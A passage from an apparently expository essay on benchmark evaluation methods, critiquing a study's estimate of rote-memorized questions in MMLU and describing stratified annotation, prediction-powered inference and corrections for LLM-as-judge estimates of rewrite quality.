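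They then divide the range of each score into five equal intervals, which makes a grid of 25 cells. Questions in the four cells with the highest memorization and lowest capability count as rote-memorized. Averaged over three older open models and two rewriters, that corner holds 20.5% of the questions. (The abstract says 19.6%, which the results section gives as the share in the opposite corner, where capability is high and memorization low.)

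The corner covers four of the grid's 25 cells, so it would hold 16% of the questions if they were spread evenly. Xu and colleagues call this the baseline when one model falls below it on GSM8K. The finding is therefore an excess of 4.5 points over the baseline, which sounds much less striking than a fifth of the questions.

Even 16% is the right comparison only if each score is spread evenly over its range. If 45% of questions had low capability scores, 45% had high memorization scores, and the two were unrelated, the corner would hold 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 20%. Showing that memorization and low capability tend to occur together requires evidence about how the two scores are related.

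Xu and colleagues report strong negative correlations, from −0.78 to −0.88, but calculate them only on questions in the two opposite corners. This selection alone would produce a correlation of about −0.87 between two unrelated, evenly spread scores.

Their results for larger corners of nine cells each are better evidence. An even spread would give about −0.57 in these corners, but the paper reports −0.79 to −0.88 for the older models. For two newer models, the values are close to −0.5 (one is printed without its minus sign). In an appendix, they also split all the questions at different memorization scores and find lower capability on the more memorized questions. A correlation over all the questions would be easier to interpret than any of these results.

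Faulty rewrites could inflate the number of questions in the rote corner, where memorization scores are high and capability scores are low. When a rewrite loses information, the model's capability score drops, which can move a question with a high memorization score into this corner. Under an even spread, 40% of questions have high memorization scores, and 60% of those start outside the corner. If 19% of rewrites were faulty, the upper limit for Qwen, up to 0.19 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 4.6% of all questions could move into the corner, enough to account for the entire excess. At the observed rate of 3.7%, the shift would be less than one percentage point. The 19% rate is a worst case, but the human check is too small to rule it out.

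The headline claim requires sound rewrites, but they wouldn't be enough to establish it. Whether a model falls in the corner doesn't depend on whether it answers the *original* question correctly. A small model that never learned how activation records work can fall there because it assigns high probability to the question's wording, without having memorized anything useful.

The 20.5% also applies only to questions that passed the filter, about a third of MMLU. Without assumptions about the rest, the share for the whole benchmark could be from about 7% to 75%.

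### Getting more out of each annotation

Annotators who check a random sample spend most of their time on rewrites with nothing wrong. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) use models' results to choose which questions experts should review. They assume that a single underlying ability explains most of the results, so they can calculate roughly what pattern of results each question should produce. For example, a question that strong models fail and weak ones pass would look suspicious. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions they flagged had problems.

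For rewrites, an obvious place to look is where a model's result changed between the two versions. Qwen's result changed on 399 of its 4,343 questions, and a random sample of 300 would include only about 28 of them. Annotators could instead check 100 of the 399 and 200 of the other 3,944. Suppose they find 30 faults in the first group and four in the second. Each group then has to count in proportion to its size:

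(399 × 0.30 + 3,944 × 0.02) / 4,343 ≈ 4.6%

Dividing 34 faults by 300 gives 11.3%, but this is not a sound estimate for the whole benchmark, since the sample deliberately included more suspicious questions. Skipping the second group would also be a mistake, because in this example it contains about 79 of the roughly 199 faults, and these are the ones a model may have hidden by answering from memory.

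Annotators should also look for faults in the original questions, because a changed answer may be due to a bad original. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that in GSM8K and three other benchmarks, the share of mislabelled or badly written questions exceeded the error rate reported for frontier models.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small human-checked sample to correct a result from a much larger unchecked one. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to machine translation, where people can rate only some of the output but a program can score all of it. The same method can correct a model's score on rewritten questions. Annotators take a random sample of the rewrites and repair any faulty ones, and the model answers both the unrepaired and the repaired versions. For each question, let g be 1 if the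 model gets the rewrite right as written, and let Z be 1 if it gets the repaired version right. Then:

corrected score = λ × (average g on unchecked rewrites) + average of (Z − λg) on checked rewrites

The number λ sets the weight given to the unchecked rewrites, and the simplest choice is 1. Suppose a model scores 74.5% on 4,000 unchecked rewrites. On 300 checked rewrites, it scores 75% before repair and 80% after. With λ = 1, its corrected score is 74.5% + (80% − 75%) = 79.5%.

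The correction works because the faults should lower the score by about as much in the unchecked rewrites as in a random sample of them. It is also more precise than using the sample alone. If the repairs turned 18 wrong answers into right ones and three right answers into wrong ones, the margin of error would be about ±3.2 points, compared with ±4.5 for the 300 repaired questions alone. Matching that precision without the unchecked rewrites would take almost 600 repaired questions. Gao and colleagues show that, with the best λ and many unchecked items, the share of annotation saved is about the square of the correlation between the results before and after repair. Here the correlation is 0.81, so the most annotation that could be saved is about 65%.

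A simpler correction applies when a model gives only yes-or-no verdicts on rewrites. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes using human labels to estimate q₁, the share of good items that the model approves, and q₀, the share of bad ones that it rejects. If the model approves a share p of all rewrites, the estimated share of sound ones is:

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

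With p = 93%, q₁ = 95% and q₀ = 60%, this is 0.53 / 0.55 ≈ 96%. But if the validator rejects only 10% of faulty rewrites, perhaps because it fills in missing conditions from memory, the denominator shrinks to 0.05, and a one-point error in p changes the estimate by 20 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability and recommends publishing the error rates and the number of human labels with the corrected result.

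These methods must account for how researchers chose the checked rewrites. If annotators pick each new item based on earlier results, the standard formulas no longer apply, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for comparing models in that situation. The methods also cannot correct annotators' mistakes. If people leave hints in the "repaired" questions, the corrected score will be too high, no matter how many questions they label.
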